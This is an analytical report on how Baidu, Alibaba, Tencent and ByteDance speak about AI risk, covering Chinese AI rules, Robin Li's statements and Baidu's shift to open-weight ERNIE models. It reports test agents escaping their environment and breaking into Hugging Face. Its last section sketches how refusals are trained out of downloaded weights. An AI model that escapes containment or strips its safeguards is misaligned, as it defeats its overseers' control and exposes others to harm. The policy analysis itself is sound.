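# AI safety positions at Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance

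## The four companies, their AI units and the kinds of risk at issue

Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are large, established Chinese internet companies that also build AI models. Each funds its AI work largely from the business that made it rich: web search for Baidu, online shopping for Alibaba, games for Tencent and short video for ByteDance. Startups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, by contrast, were founded to build AI models.

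Executives at Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance often talk about AI, mostly about products and spending and occasionally about its dangers. How seriously to take a remark about danger depends on who made it and which danger they meant, and both can be hard to establish. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent each put a new person in charge of their models between December 2025 and September 2026. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so a promise of "AI safety" can refer to anything from censorship to keeping AI under human control.

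### Who speaks for AI at each company

Baidu started in Beijing in 2000 as a search engine and has a billion users, according to its World Economic Forum profile. Its advertising business has weakened lately, and AI has made up part of the loss. Baidu (2026) attributed 53% of its general business revenue in the third quarter of 2026 to AI-powered products. Its models are called ERNIE. Robin Li, co-founder and chief executive, speaks for the company on AI. His theme at the Baidu World conference in November 2026 was the "intelligent organization", according to Baidu (2026). In November 2025, Baidu created a foundation-model department whose head, Wu Tian, reported directly to Li. She gave up the post in May 2026 and had left Baidu by late October, according to 快科技's *入职20年 百度集团副总裁吴甜离职 97后接棒* (2026). Her successor is Sun Tianxiang, born in 1997, whose appointment 雷峰网's *百度基础模型换将，这一次把牌交给年轻人*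 presented in July as a move by Baidu to put young people in charge.

Alibaba runs the Taobao and Tmall shopping platforms and a large cloud-computing business, through which it sells access to its Qwen models. The chairman, Joe Tsai, and the chief executive, Eddie Wu, both speak for the group on AI, and Alibaba (2026) quoted both in its release for the September 2026 Apsara conference, the cloud unit's yearly showcase. Wu is the more important to follow because the model builders now report to him. 正见TrueView (2026) described how this happened in *周靖人走下主舞台*. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, left suddenly in March 2026, and Zhou Jingren, chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, stood in for him. In June Alibaba moved the model team into a new division called Token Foundry, under Wu's direct control, and made Zhou chief scientist, a more senior title with fewer responsibilities. In September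 Liu Dayiheng became head of the Qwen language models, according to two employees cited in The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. Liu had been at Alibaba since 2021, and 杨 (2026), in *消息称刘大一恒将出任阿里千问大模型新负责人*, noted that his name is on most of the main Qwen technical reports.

Tencent owns WeChat, the messaging app, and one of the world's largest games businesses. Its model family is Hunyuan, whose latest generation, Hy4, came out in November 2026. Pony Ma, the co-founder and chief executive, rarely appears in public. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher born in 1998, usually speaks for the company on AI. He joined in December 2025 as chief AI scientist and reports to Tencent's president, Martin Lau. Tencent merged Hunyuan's language and multimodal departments in July, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source Says* (multimodal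 models handle images, sound and video as well as text). 零态LT (2026), in *执掌腾讯AI的姚顺雨，坐到了马化腾旁边*, emphasized provincial television footage from 8 October that showed Yao sitting beside Ma during an official visit. On 21 November, Yao and his team answered questions on Reddit for two hours, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*.

ByteDance, the parent of TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, has the least obvious public voice of the four. Its Seed unit builds its models, which most Chinese users use through the chatbot Doubao. Seedance is its video generator. Wu Yonghui, who came from Google in 2025, leads Seed. 钛媒体's *字节Seed大重组* described an autumn reorganisation under him and reports that Seed's head of model evaluation, Huang Wenhao, had left. The founder, Zhang Yiming, handed the chief executive's post to his co-founder Liang Rubo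 in 2021, but he still addresses the AI staff and the press still treats his words as company policy. Seed has reportedly formed an Alignment and Preparedness team recently and is recruiting ten researchers for it, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*.

Because of this turnover, a view that a model lead expressed in 2024 or 2025 may belong to someone who now works elsewhere, as Lin does. The chief executives and founders have stayed, and most of the statements that can be traced over several years come from them.

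### AGI, open models and the kinds of risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Speakers define it differently, so a date for AGI means little without the speaker's definition. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that surpasses humans in all areas. Eddie Wu has declared it Alibaba's goal, and Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026) defined his term similarly. One possible route from AGI to ASI is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves the methods and models used to build its successors, with less and less human work.

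An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, run and modify. The press often calls such models open source. Baidu put the 280 billion parameters of its ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users can reach it only through the developer's service. The developer can monitor, patch or switch off a closed model, but cannot recall open weights once others have copied them.

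Content safety means keeping a model's output within the law, censorship rules and company policy. A Chinese chatbot's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 is one example, and a refusal to write pornography is another.

Frontier risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the example of a model that helps somebody develop a dangerous pathogen. Cyberattacks are another example.

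Loss of control is the frontier risk that people will no longer be able to direct, correct or stop an AI system. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a small and temporary incident that is the nearest thing to a real case so far. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, adds that Hugging Face investigated the intrusion with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work.

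### The rules the four work under

Chinese law on AI is strictest about content. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service able to sway opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. To pass under a technical standard issued in February 2024, a developer had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, sample at least 1,000 of them, and show that at least 90% of the model's answers were acceptable. The risks ranged from incitement against the state to discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of other people's rights. Since September 2025, separate rules have required services to label what their models generate, with a notice that users can see and an identifier in the file's metadata. Platforms that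 spread such material also have duties, so these rules apply to Tencent and ByteDance both as AI providers and as platforms.

Loss of control is covered in a non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. It acknowledged that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humans for control. According to The Straits Times, the expanded version of September 2025 described the risk more sharply, saying AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence and then start to acquire resources and seek power. The new version also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the CAC's website tied to threats to human survival.

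The framework is guidance and sets no test that a model must pass before release. Joint guidelines of May 2026 on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) come closer to an obligation. They call on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, and they list "operational loss of control" among the security risks. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control, though the state-run Global Times dismissed Anthropic's later appeal for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic. Singer and colleagues surveyed the field in June 2025 and found no binding frontier safety requirements on Chinese developers. A Foreign Ministry official said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, which suggests that such requirements were still missing.

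A company can be strict about content and silent about frontier risk because Chinese rules treat the two differently. It must pass content tests to enter the Chinese market, and failing them draws the regulator's attention, but no rule requires it to publish anything about pathogens or self-replication. Disclosure may even hurt the company, since announcing a dangerous capability invites questions about why it built one.

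There is also a technical reason. A content test checks a model's replies to a list of questions, while a frontier-risk test measures what the model can do, including after someone has removed its refusals. A model might score perfectly on the 2024 standard and still be able to write a working exploit for someone who has downloaded and retrained it. The two kinds of safety overlap for users of the company's own chatbot, because training a model to refuse political questions can also teach it to refuse questions about nerve agents. But that training does little about modified open weights and nothing about an agent that misbehaves unprompted.

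The silence is only partial. Singer and colleagues found that China's state-backed testing bodies check for both output that harms the national image and advice on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of that work was sometimes unclear. Tencent named cyber and biological risks when it released Hy4. A company that has published nothing on loss of control may still have discussed it at length in private.

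### How far a statement commits a company

The four companies' statements are recorded in several forms, some of which would be much harder for a company to abandon than others.

Results announcements and earnings calls are the companies' most binding statements. Baidu and Alibaba shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and Tencent's trade in Hong Kong, so executives who mislead investors about facts risk lawsuits and regulatory action. Statements of ambition are less binding. In August 2026, Baidu's management said ERNIE would return to the industry's top tier, according to TechNode's *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026). The promise implied that ERNIE had slipped, and shareholders could not enforce it. ByteDance is private and holds no public earnings calls.

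A model report is the technical paper or system card that a developer publishes with a model. It makes claims about one product, and outsiders can often check them. Tencent's statement on Hy4 is one such claim. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reported that the company had filtered exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing out of the training data. Anyone who downloads Hy4 can measure how well it attacks a system, but only Tencent can see what it removed. A frontier safety framework would commit a developer further ahead of time, because it sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

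Company principles and industry pledges are weaker because, although they carry the company's name, they tend to be so general that it is hard to say what would count as a breach. A speech commits only the speaker's reputation, and only loosely. For example, Robin Li repeatedly dismissed open models as a business, but Baidu still released ERNIE for download.

Leaked memos and accounts of internal meetings commit nobody, which is probably why they are the most candid. City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant* relayed local media reports that Zhang Yiming had told ByteDance's AI staff not to expect technical parity with the top American labs before 2029 or 2030. It is hard to imagine him saying so on a stage. But the words had passed through unnamed listeners, a Chinese outlet and a translation before they reached English readers, and any of these could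 have bent them. Staff rumours are worse. On 27 November 2026 Alibaba denied that Qwen's post-training chief, Zhou Hao, had left, and said it would sue the publisher of the story, as TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026) reported. (Post-training is the stage at which developers shape a raw model's behaviour, refusals included, so the identity of its chief is of some interest for safety.)

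Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, the Hong Kong newspaper that supplies a good deal of the English-language reporting on all four companies. Readers can check the public remarks it reports, such as Yao Shunyu's at a Tencent summit (Deng, 2026, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*), but its judgments about who is ahead call for more care.

Some of the best-known Chinese warnings about human extinction come from people who do not speak for any of the four companies. Zhang Yaqin, president of Baidu until 2019, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk in 2023. He was then a dean at Tsinghua University, so his signature is not evidence of Baidu's position. Singer and colleagues credit Chinese participation in the statement with helping to make AI safety a legitimate subject for policy in China.

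## Baidu: what Robin Li has said about AI risk

Robin Li has spoken publicly about the dangers of AI since at least 2018, but the danger he describes keeps changing. He warned about the misuse of personal data in 2018 and 2019, stagnation in 2023, slow progress in 2024, and an investment bubble in November 2026. He also gave Baidu a set of ethics principles that put control of AI first, but his reported speeches do not address loss of control.

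### Privacy and the four principles, 2018–2019

On 26 March 2018, Li said in answer to questions at the China Development Forum, an annual conference in Beijing, that Chinese consumers were often willing to let companies use some of their personal data in return for convenience. Pandaily's *Baidu CEO* (2018) quoted him at length, including the conditions he attached. He said the exchange had to happen "under the premise of privacy protection", companies had a responsibility to keep user data secure, and any use of the data had to respect users' rights. Pandaily left these conditions out of its headline, which described Chinese consumers as favouring efficiency "at the expense of privacy". The version without the conditions was the one that spread, and many Chinese internet users angrily objected that Li did not speak for them.

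The dispute was about an ordinary corporate harm, a company exploiting its users' data. But in the same session Li made another argument, which he was still making in 2026. He said that 500 people died in car accidents every day and nobody seemed concerned, while the whole world worried about a single Uber accident. A self-driving Uber had killed a pedestrian in Arizona eight days earlier. Li expected fully autonomous roads within three to five years.

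Baidu credited Robin Li with four principles of AI ethics in its 2020 environmental, social and governance (ESG) report, according to Federated Hermes' *Baidu* (2025), a case study by an investment manager that has pressed Baidu about AI since 2019. The highest principle is that AI must be safe and controllable. The others are to give people more equal access to technology, to help humans learn and grow "rather than surpassing and replacing" them, and to bring them more freedom.

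In a November 2018 interview with The Beijing News, translated by the China Media Project, Li said the highest principle of AI was *anquan* (safety or security), by which he meant protecting customers' lives, property and privacy. This is more modest than preventing loss of control, which the phrase "safe and controllable" suggests. His principle about not surpassing humans goes further. It rejects the aim of building AI that outdoes people and takes their place, which is close to what those who worry about loss of control have in mind.

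In March 2019 Li, then a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, told the advisory body's plenary session that China led in AI but had only just started to discuss the ethics. According to China Daily's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019), he wanted the government to lead research on AI ethics, leading companies to take more responsibility for putting ethical principles into practice, and international exchanges to seek a consensus. Baidu would have been among those companies. He mentioned a "new relationship between machines and humans", but the concrete danger he gave was again the leakage of personal data.

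### Twenty months in the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI (2018) announced Baidu as its first Chinese member on 16 October 2018. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM had founded the group in 2016 to develop ethical guidelines, and it had more than 70 partners by the time Baidu joined. AI Business' *Baidu Becomes First Chinese Member Of Global AI Ethics Group* (2018) quoted Baidu's president, Zhang Yaqin, as saying that safety, fairness and transparency "should not be an afterthought". Zhang signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI some years after he left Baidu.

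Baidu left the partnership in June 2020. The partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, said Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021, according to Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020), which excerpted a WIRED report. In a statement reprinted by the Indian government's portal IndiaAI, Baidu said it was in talks about renewing its membership and remained committed to ethical AI. It does not appear to have rejoined. Oddly, Baidu had reaffirmed its active participation the same year it left, according to Federated Hermes, and described case studies on fairness and bias that it was preparing with other members.

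The financial explanation for Baidu's departure is weak. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, in the newsletter The Batch, cited WIRED's estimate that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars for membership and gave Baidu's 2019 revenue as $15.4 billion. A fee of $300,000 would be about 0.002% of that. The experts it mentioned blamed growing tension between the United States and China. They are probably at least partly right, though they seem to have inferred this from the timing, and companies do cancel memberships of little benefit in a bad year. Leaving had little bearing on Baidu's work on frontier risk, because the partnership then focused on issues such as digital privacy and algorithmic bias.

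### Stagnation as the greater danger, 2023

In the spring of 2023, thousands of researchers and entrepreneurs signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing more advanced AI. Li took the opposite side on 18 May at the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin, where he said that the greatest danger for humanity was stagnation and the absence of invention and progress, not the uncertainty that innovation brings. China Daily's *Baidu CEO* also reports that he said large models would create new jobs rather than reduce employment. Baidu had an interest in the matter. It had launched its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, in March and did not open it to the public until August, according to Yicai.

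Li gives the reasoning behind this view in Lancaster University's *Baidu's Robin Li on Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that technological innovation drives growth and that innovation depends on feedback. He gives the example of a blind person trying to solve a Rubik's cube at one turn per second. Without help, he says, this takes 137 billion years, but it takes only two and a half minutes if somebody tells the player after each turn whether it brought the solution closer. (The cube has about 43 quintillion positions, so the first figure should be closer to 1.4 trillion years.) Li concludes that companies cannot innovate behind closed doors and have to put products on the market and learn from the people who use them.

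On 26 June 2023, Li sounded more cautious. He told a conference in Qufu that comprehensive laws, institutions and ethical standards were vital to the healthy development of AI and that developers should give priority to preventing risk, China Daily reported. He did not specify which risks. He also wanted the rules to leave room for experiment, adaptation and "course correction". China's Interim Measures for generative AI were still in draft, so this was partly lobbying for rules that would let companies make mistakes and fix them. Consistent with his remarks in May, he wanted regulation that would not stop companies from developing AI.

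### Dates for AGI, and what happens to jobs

Li said at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, on 22 May 2024 that he thought AGI was more than ten years away, while other people were talking about two years or five. By AGI he meant a computer as smart as a human, or sometimes smarter. NBC Bay Area quoted him as saying that the most powerful models were far from that and that "we don't know" how to get there. He also said he feared that the technology "is not improving fast enough".

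The day before, as a guest of President Macron at the Élysée Palace, Li had said that companies like Baidu must ensure AI develops in a socially responsible way. Yicai reported both remarks and his reason for wanting more speed. He argued that a country's GDP is its people's productivity multiplied by their number, so a country with generative AI or AGI could have "the productivity of eight billion people", and AI as good as humans would solve the population problem. He used France as his example, but the argument matters at least as much to China, whose population is ageing. It is hard to reconcile with his own principle that AI should not replace humans. AI that makes up for missing workers does the work those people would have done, and his argument includes no reason why employers would use it only to fill vacancies.

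Later in 2024, at a Harvard Business Review conference, Li estimated that AI would become smarter than humans in 10 to 30 years, according to Tech.co's *Baidu CEO Says AI Bubble Will Burst*. He expected no widespread job losses before then, but urged companies, governments and ordinary people to prepare. He also said, prematurely, that the inaccuracy of chatbots had "pretty much been solved".

Counted from 2024, Li's estimate puts AGI between 2034 and 2054. Campbell (2026) interviewed him for TIME in January, in *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*. According to an abstract of the interview (TIME, 2026), Li contrasted China's practical policy of applying AI with an American "Manhattan Project" approach to AGI. Press accounts of his speeches in November 2026 contain no date for AGI either. He does not appear to have revised his 2024 estimate, and it is unclear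 whether he still holds it.

He has shifted more visibly on jobs. In 2023 he said AI would create them. In the January 2026 interview he acknowledged the concern that AI would displace workers, as well as the energy its development uses. By November he was saying that jobs would not disappear but would "converge" into two kinds, builders who create new things and sellers who win other people's trust, though he did not say how many of each a company would need.

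### November 2026: the intelligent organisation and the bubble

Agents became Li's main theme in 2026. At Baidu's developer conference in May, he talked about "self-evolution", in which agents would learn continuously from their environment, check their own results and correct their own errors. They would then need far less human intervention, according to TechNode's *Baidu Create 2026 CEO says AI is moving from model competition* (2026). Li presented this ability as progress, but people who worry about loss of control would want to watch it closely.

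At Baidu World on 12 November he extended the idea to the whole company. He gave three principles for an "intelligent organisation": break down the boundaries between jobs, record what employees know so that agents can use it, and design work as closed loops. Xinhua's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026) reports that Li explained the loops with a formula, in which a measurable goal plus "looping" gives continuous evolution, and said a company would come to consist of countless such loops and be highly automated. Baidu offered itself as the example. TechNode's *Baidu’s Robin Li says AI’s next phase is the “intelligent organization”* (2026) reported from company figures that the number of agents active inside Baidu each day had risen in a year from about 5,000 to 37,000, and the number of tasks they completed each week from 84,000 to more than a million.

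The only control in this scheme is measuring results, which will catch an agent that does its task badly but would pass one that hits its target in a way nobody authorised. At the conference, Li discussed the limits of AI with Yang Yuanqing, the chief executive of Lenovo. Yang insisted that people must still make the final decision, at least in supply planning, while Li stressed the emotional ties between people. Both thought it too early to judge AI by its return on investment, according to 中华网's *李彦宏再谈AI转型的坑* (2026).

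Within a week, Li was calling the lack of returns on AI the most urgent problem of the year. Speaking on 17 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) CEO Summit in Shenzhen, he said AI had spread into everyday business more slowly than expected, and most companies that used it had seen no rise in revenue or profit. If that did not change, he said, fears of a bubble could come true, according to AsiaOne's *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble* (2026).

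Li's two positions are consistent if he meant that one company may experiment for years without counting the money but a whole industry may not. His view of the bubble has changed, however. He denied that there was one in the 2018 Beijing News interview, then predicted in 2024 that about 1% of AI companies would come through it as winners. He also had a commercial interest in what he recommended in 2026. Baidu had reported its sixth consecutive fall in quarterly revenue the day before the summit, according to CNA's *Head of China's Baidu warns of AI 'bubble' ahead of APEC talks*, and it sells what he recommended: agents, cloud computing and a new exchange where customers buy access to models.

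Li made one general remark on risk at the summit, while discussing the gap between richer and poorer economies. He said that risk was no reason not to go forward, and that policy should minimize it so that everybody could benefit. 澎湃新闻's *李彦宏：AI在应用层渗透低于预期* (2026), the fullest account of the two discussions, places this remark next to his case for driverless cars. Li said that more than a million people die on the roads each year and that driverless technology is about ten times safer than a human driver.

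None of these accounts mentions loss of control, although Xi Jinping and Donald Trump were expected to discuss the risks of AI two days later. Safety did come up on Li's own panel, where Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, said it would become a crucial challenge once robots worked in more everyday settings, according to Yicai's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026). 香港01's *Anthropic聯手OpenAI呼籲放慢AI發展？* does not mention Li in its account of the autumn's debate over slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had opened that debate on 12 September by calling for slower progress at the frontier, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had backed him. Li does not seem to have published a view on it.

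### Is stopping the greater risk?

Under many of these statements lies a single argument: people notice the harm a new technology does and overlook the harm that comes from not having it. Applied to a slowdown, it can be written as a comparison. Suppose that a pause of *T* years costs society *B* in lost benefits each year, and that it lowers the probability of a catastrophe of size *L* by Δ*p*. The pause does more harm than good if

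*T* × *B* > Δ*p* × *L*.

Li in effect claims that the left side is larger, but for AI in general he doesn't give a figure for any of the four quantities or a way to find one.

For driverless cars, the benefits and harms could be estimated. If the technology is ten times safer, replacing every human driver would save about 900,000 of the million lives lost on the roads each year. The factor of ten comes from Li, who runs a robotaxi business, but even a factor of two would save half a million. The possible harm is also measured in road deaths, and it would show up in accident statistics fairly soon. Li's argument is good here, and critics of robotaxis should have to answer it.

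It doesn't apply to the most capable models. Nobody has a reliable estimate of Δ*p* for them, and in the worst case *L* could include everyone alive, so even a very small Δ*p* would outweigh years of lost growth. Advocates of a pause also lack reliable estimates. But Li claimed that stagnation is the *greatest* danger, and ranking dangers requires some idea of their size.

His date for AGI supplies part of the missing argument. If AGI is more than ten years off, a pause now prevents very little, and Δ*p* is close to zero. But his reason for the date was that nobody knows how to build AGI, which is as good a reason to doubt 2034 as to doubt 2026. He expected fully autonomous roads by 2023 at the latest, but they had not arrived in November 2026, when he was still asking governments to open their roads to driverless cars. That miss suggests he tends to forecast too early, which would support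 a late date for AGI, but one miss is weak evidence.

Some of the danger also comes before AGI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not need to match humans at everything to escape their test environment. And the choice between innovation and stagnation leaves out Amodei's proposal to improve the most capable models more slowly. Baidu could keep adding robotaxis and customer-service agents during such a slowdown.

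A defender of Li could accept most of this and still argue that delay causes real losses to people alive now, while Δ*p* is a guess, and the executives who guess high run the leading companies. Zhu Youping, a researcher at China's State Information Center, told the Chinese outlet 三里河, in an interview carried by 香港01, that the calls for a slowdown mix genuine anxiety about safety with commercial motives, and that smaller firms may not be able to afford the testing and audits that high safety standards require. A company that slows down alone may also lose its place to a rival. The defender could add that Li wants companies to build useful products and leave the race for AGI to others, which looks like the safer course. Baidu's promise to investors in August 2026 to bring ERNIE back to the top tier weakens this last point.

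The best argument against a pause is that developers find out what goes wrong with a system largely by releasing it, so a pause would also cut off the lessons that make AI safer. This is right for most software, but it assumes that people will survive every mistake and be able to repair it. The player can always turn the cube back, but would need a different method if one wrong turn locked it for good. Course correction also requires someone who notices the mistake and has the authority to act on it.

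### What Baidu's ethics committee can decide

Baidu set up a technology ethics committee in November 2023. It may have done so just to comply with Chinese trial rules that took effect that December, which require organisations whose AI research touches ethically sensitive areas to have such a committee. In August 2024 Baidu published its "Baidu AI Ethics Measures", which build on Li's four principles. According to Federated Hermes, the measures provide for oversight by the committee, continuing training in AI, work on industry standards and engagement with stakeholders.

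Federated Hermes asked Baidu to publish principles in 2019, wrote to Li in 2020, offered a meeting in 2022 and repeated both requests in 2023. Baidu replied in 2020, explaining how it blocked harmful content, trained customers, collected user feedback and reduced algorithmic bias, all of which concern content safety and fairness.

When the investor finally met Baidu in Beijing in 2024, it suggested that the company consider describing "no-go" areas, meaning uses of AI that carry an unacceptable risk. Presumably the Measures did not already contain them. This reservation deserves attention because the investor was writing up its own lobbying as a case study and had some reason to present the outcome as a success.

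The committee's powers are therefore unclear. Oversight could mean vetoing releases or reading a report once a year. Federated Hermes mentions no power to stop a product, no members and no decisions by the committee. Without no-go areas, there is also no published limit that would oblige the committee to act if Baidu crossed it. No public document seems to show whether the committee reviewed ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base before Baidu put the weights on Hugging Face in November 2026, or whether it could have prevented the release.

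## Baidu: why Robin Li opposed open models and then released them

Robin Li argued for closed models throughout 2024, then announced an open one in February 2025. He explained both positions in speeches and on an earnings call, giving commercial and technical reasons but no safety reasons, even though a company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them.

### The case for closed models, 2024

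Li made his case mainly in two talks to Baidu staff, both of which leaked. Liu (2024) reported the first in *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu’s Li Says*, a day after Li gave it on 11 April, and Pandaily's *Baidu CEO Robin Li* quotes it at length. Sina Technology obtained the second, which Wallstreetcn published in English on 11 September as *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024). The leaks seem to match what he said in public. Sun (2024) reports in *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S* that Li also called open models inefficient at a developers' conference in Shenzhen in April 2024.

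In the April talk, Li said Baidu's staff had argued intensely over whether to open ERNIE when it came out in March 2023. Management expected several other companies to publish open models anyway, so one more would make little difference, and Baidu would have had to pay to maintain a separate open version. By 2024 he could cite open models from Meta (Llama), the French company Mistral and, in China, Baichuan and Alibaba.

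He then rejected the comparison with open-source software. Anyone who finds a fault in Linux can read the code, fix it and share the fix, so the program improves as more people work on it. Nobody can tell from reading a model's parameters why they have the values they do. Li said Llama therefore remained Meta's work, even though Meta invited outsiders to contribute. He is right about reading parameters, but outsiders can still improve a model by training it further on their own data, which doesn't require understanding individual parameters. Unlike fixes to Linux, though, their improvements rarely make it into the original.

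Li also claimed that closed models were stronger and cheaper to run. In April he said that the strongest models in China and the United States were all closed, and that the best small models were distilled from large ones (trained on a larger model's output), so whoever owned the best large model could also make the best small ones. That month Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, dismissed the view that open models are inferior as "nonsense", according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2024).

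Li explained the cost advantage in September. The chips that run a model cost about the same whether they are busy or idle, so the cost of producing one token (a word or part of a word) is roughly

*c* = *G* / (*R* × *u*),

where *G* is the hourly cost of a chip, *R* the number of tokens it can produce in an hour at full load, and *u* the share of that capacity in use. Li put *u* for ERNIE at over 90%, because many customers shared the same machines. A company that ran its own copy of an open model at, say, 10% would pay nine times as much per token. But *u* depends on who runs the model and for how many customers. A cloud company can serve an open model to thousands of customers at once and keep its chips just as busy, so Li had a good argument against running your own copy and a poor one against open weights.

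Li also argued in April that only closed models make money, and TechNode quoted him as saying that "only by making money can we attract computational resources and talent". In September he suggested that closed models should be called commercial models. He still saw a place for open models in teaching and research.

In July 2024, between the two talks, Li told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that both open and closed models were useless without applications (Liu 2024, *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*). He has kept to this view since, which may have made it easier for him to reverse his choice between open and closed models.

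### DeepSeek and the reversal, 2025

Early in 2025 DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with open models that it said performed about as well as OpenAI's and cost less to run. Li, who had opposed open models, spoke in favor of them at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in the second week of February. If you open things up, he said, many people "will be curious enough to try it", and the technology will spread much faster. RTHK's *Baidu to make latest Ernie AI model open-source* (2025), which carried a Reuters report, quoted the remark and covered the announcements that followed. On 13 February Baidu said its chatbot would be free from April, and a day later it said it would make its upcoming ERNIE 4.5 models open-source from 30 June.

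On the earnings call of 18 February, a Citigroup analyst asked about the reasons for this. Li answered that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening the best models "can greatly help adoption", because people want to try an open model out of curiosity. He also cited confidence in Baidu's "technology leadership" (*BIDU Q4 2024 Earnings Call*).

Li's second reason, leadership, is hard to believe. In the same answer he said that ERNIE's last major upgrade dated from October 2023, sixteen months earlier. In September 2024 he had told staff that a company that always stayed six months ahead might hold 70% of the market. In January 2025, according to figures Reuters used, ERNIE Bot had 13 million monthly users, against 33.7 million for DeepSeek and 78.6 million for ByteDance's Doubao. With about a sixth of Doubao's users, Baidu had a good reason other than leadership to give its model away.

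Baidu launched ERNIE 4.5 as a free service in March 2025, along with X1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers (Fortune, 2025). On 30 June it published the weights of ten ERNIE 4.5 variants under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work. They ranged from 0.3 billion parameters to 424 billion, of which 47 billion were active at a time. One of the large versions beat a comparable DeepSeek model on 22 of 28 benchmarks, according to The Decoder, but Baidu published no comparison with leading reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, and it did not release X1's weights. Li, who had argued for much of 2024 that a supplier needs customers who pay for its own model, said the goal was to let developers build applications without high costs or dependence on one supplier.

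### What became of the 2024 arguments

Li still argued that open models differ from open-source software. In a November 2025 interview, which Campbell published two months later, he said that such models are "not really open source, it's open weight", since outsiders get the parameters without the training data and cannot reproduce the model. He had made a similar argument when discussing Linux. It was no longer an objection to openness, because he now favored openness as a way to get people to try the model, which does not require anyone to improve it. Even then, he did not think openness was "the key for value creation".

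Li dropped the claim that closed models are stronger without explaining why. In April 2024 he had said that closed models would stay ahead permanently, but ten months later he promised investors that the models he was about to open would be Baidu's best ever. He never returned to the cost argument either, and Baidu's own cloud platform undermined it. By the February call, the platform offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 alongside ERNIE, and one of his colleagues told analysts that Baidu could run any model it hosted at a very competitive price.

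On the same call, an executive also partly answered the argument about money, saying that customers who started using models through Baidu's platform tended to spend more on its cloud services afterwards. If so, a model can pay for itself without being sold. Baidu's later results fit this. According to Baidu, its AI cloud infrastructure brought in 8.2 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, 94% more than a year before, and revenue from outside customers' use of tokens rose by 1,159%, though a percentage that size usually means a small starting point. 蓝鲸新闻's *百度李彦宏：目标让文心回到第一梯队* (2026) reported that Baidu's Kunlun chips also run rivals' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Tencent's Hy3, so Baidu can earn money even when a customer prefers somebody else's model. The published figures don't separate ERNIE from the other models, so they can't show whether releasing it openly made Baidu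 money.

Li's remaining reason from 2023 was that the world already had enough open models. There were many more by 2025, so by his logic another one should have mattered even less. Baidu presumably had more to lose by then if it kept its models closed, because developers were trying DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen first, but Li did not address this.

### The safety case for and against open weights

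Besides patching a closed model or switching it off, its developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and ban suspicious accounts. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, only the trained refusals are left, and these are fairly easy to remove. The downloader collects examples of the model complying with requests it would normally refuse, and trains it a little further on them. This weakens the refusals, preserves most of the model's other abilities, and costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did.

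The developer also cannot recall copies of the model, even if someone discovers a year later that it is good at writing exploits. The permissions granted by Apache 2.0 are irrevocable, so the developer cannot withdraw them legally either.

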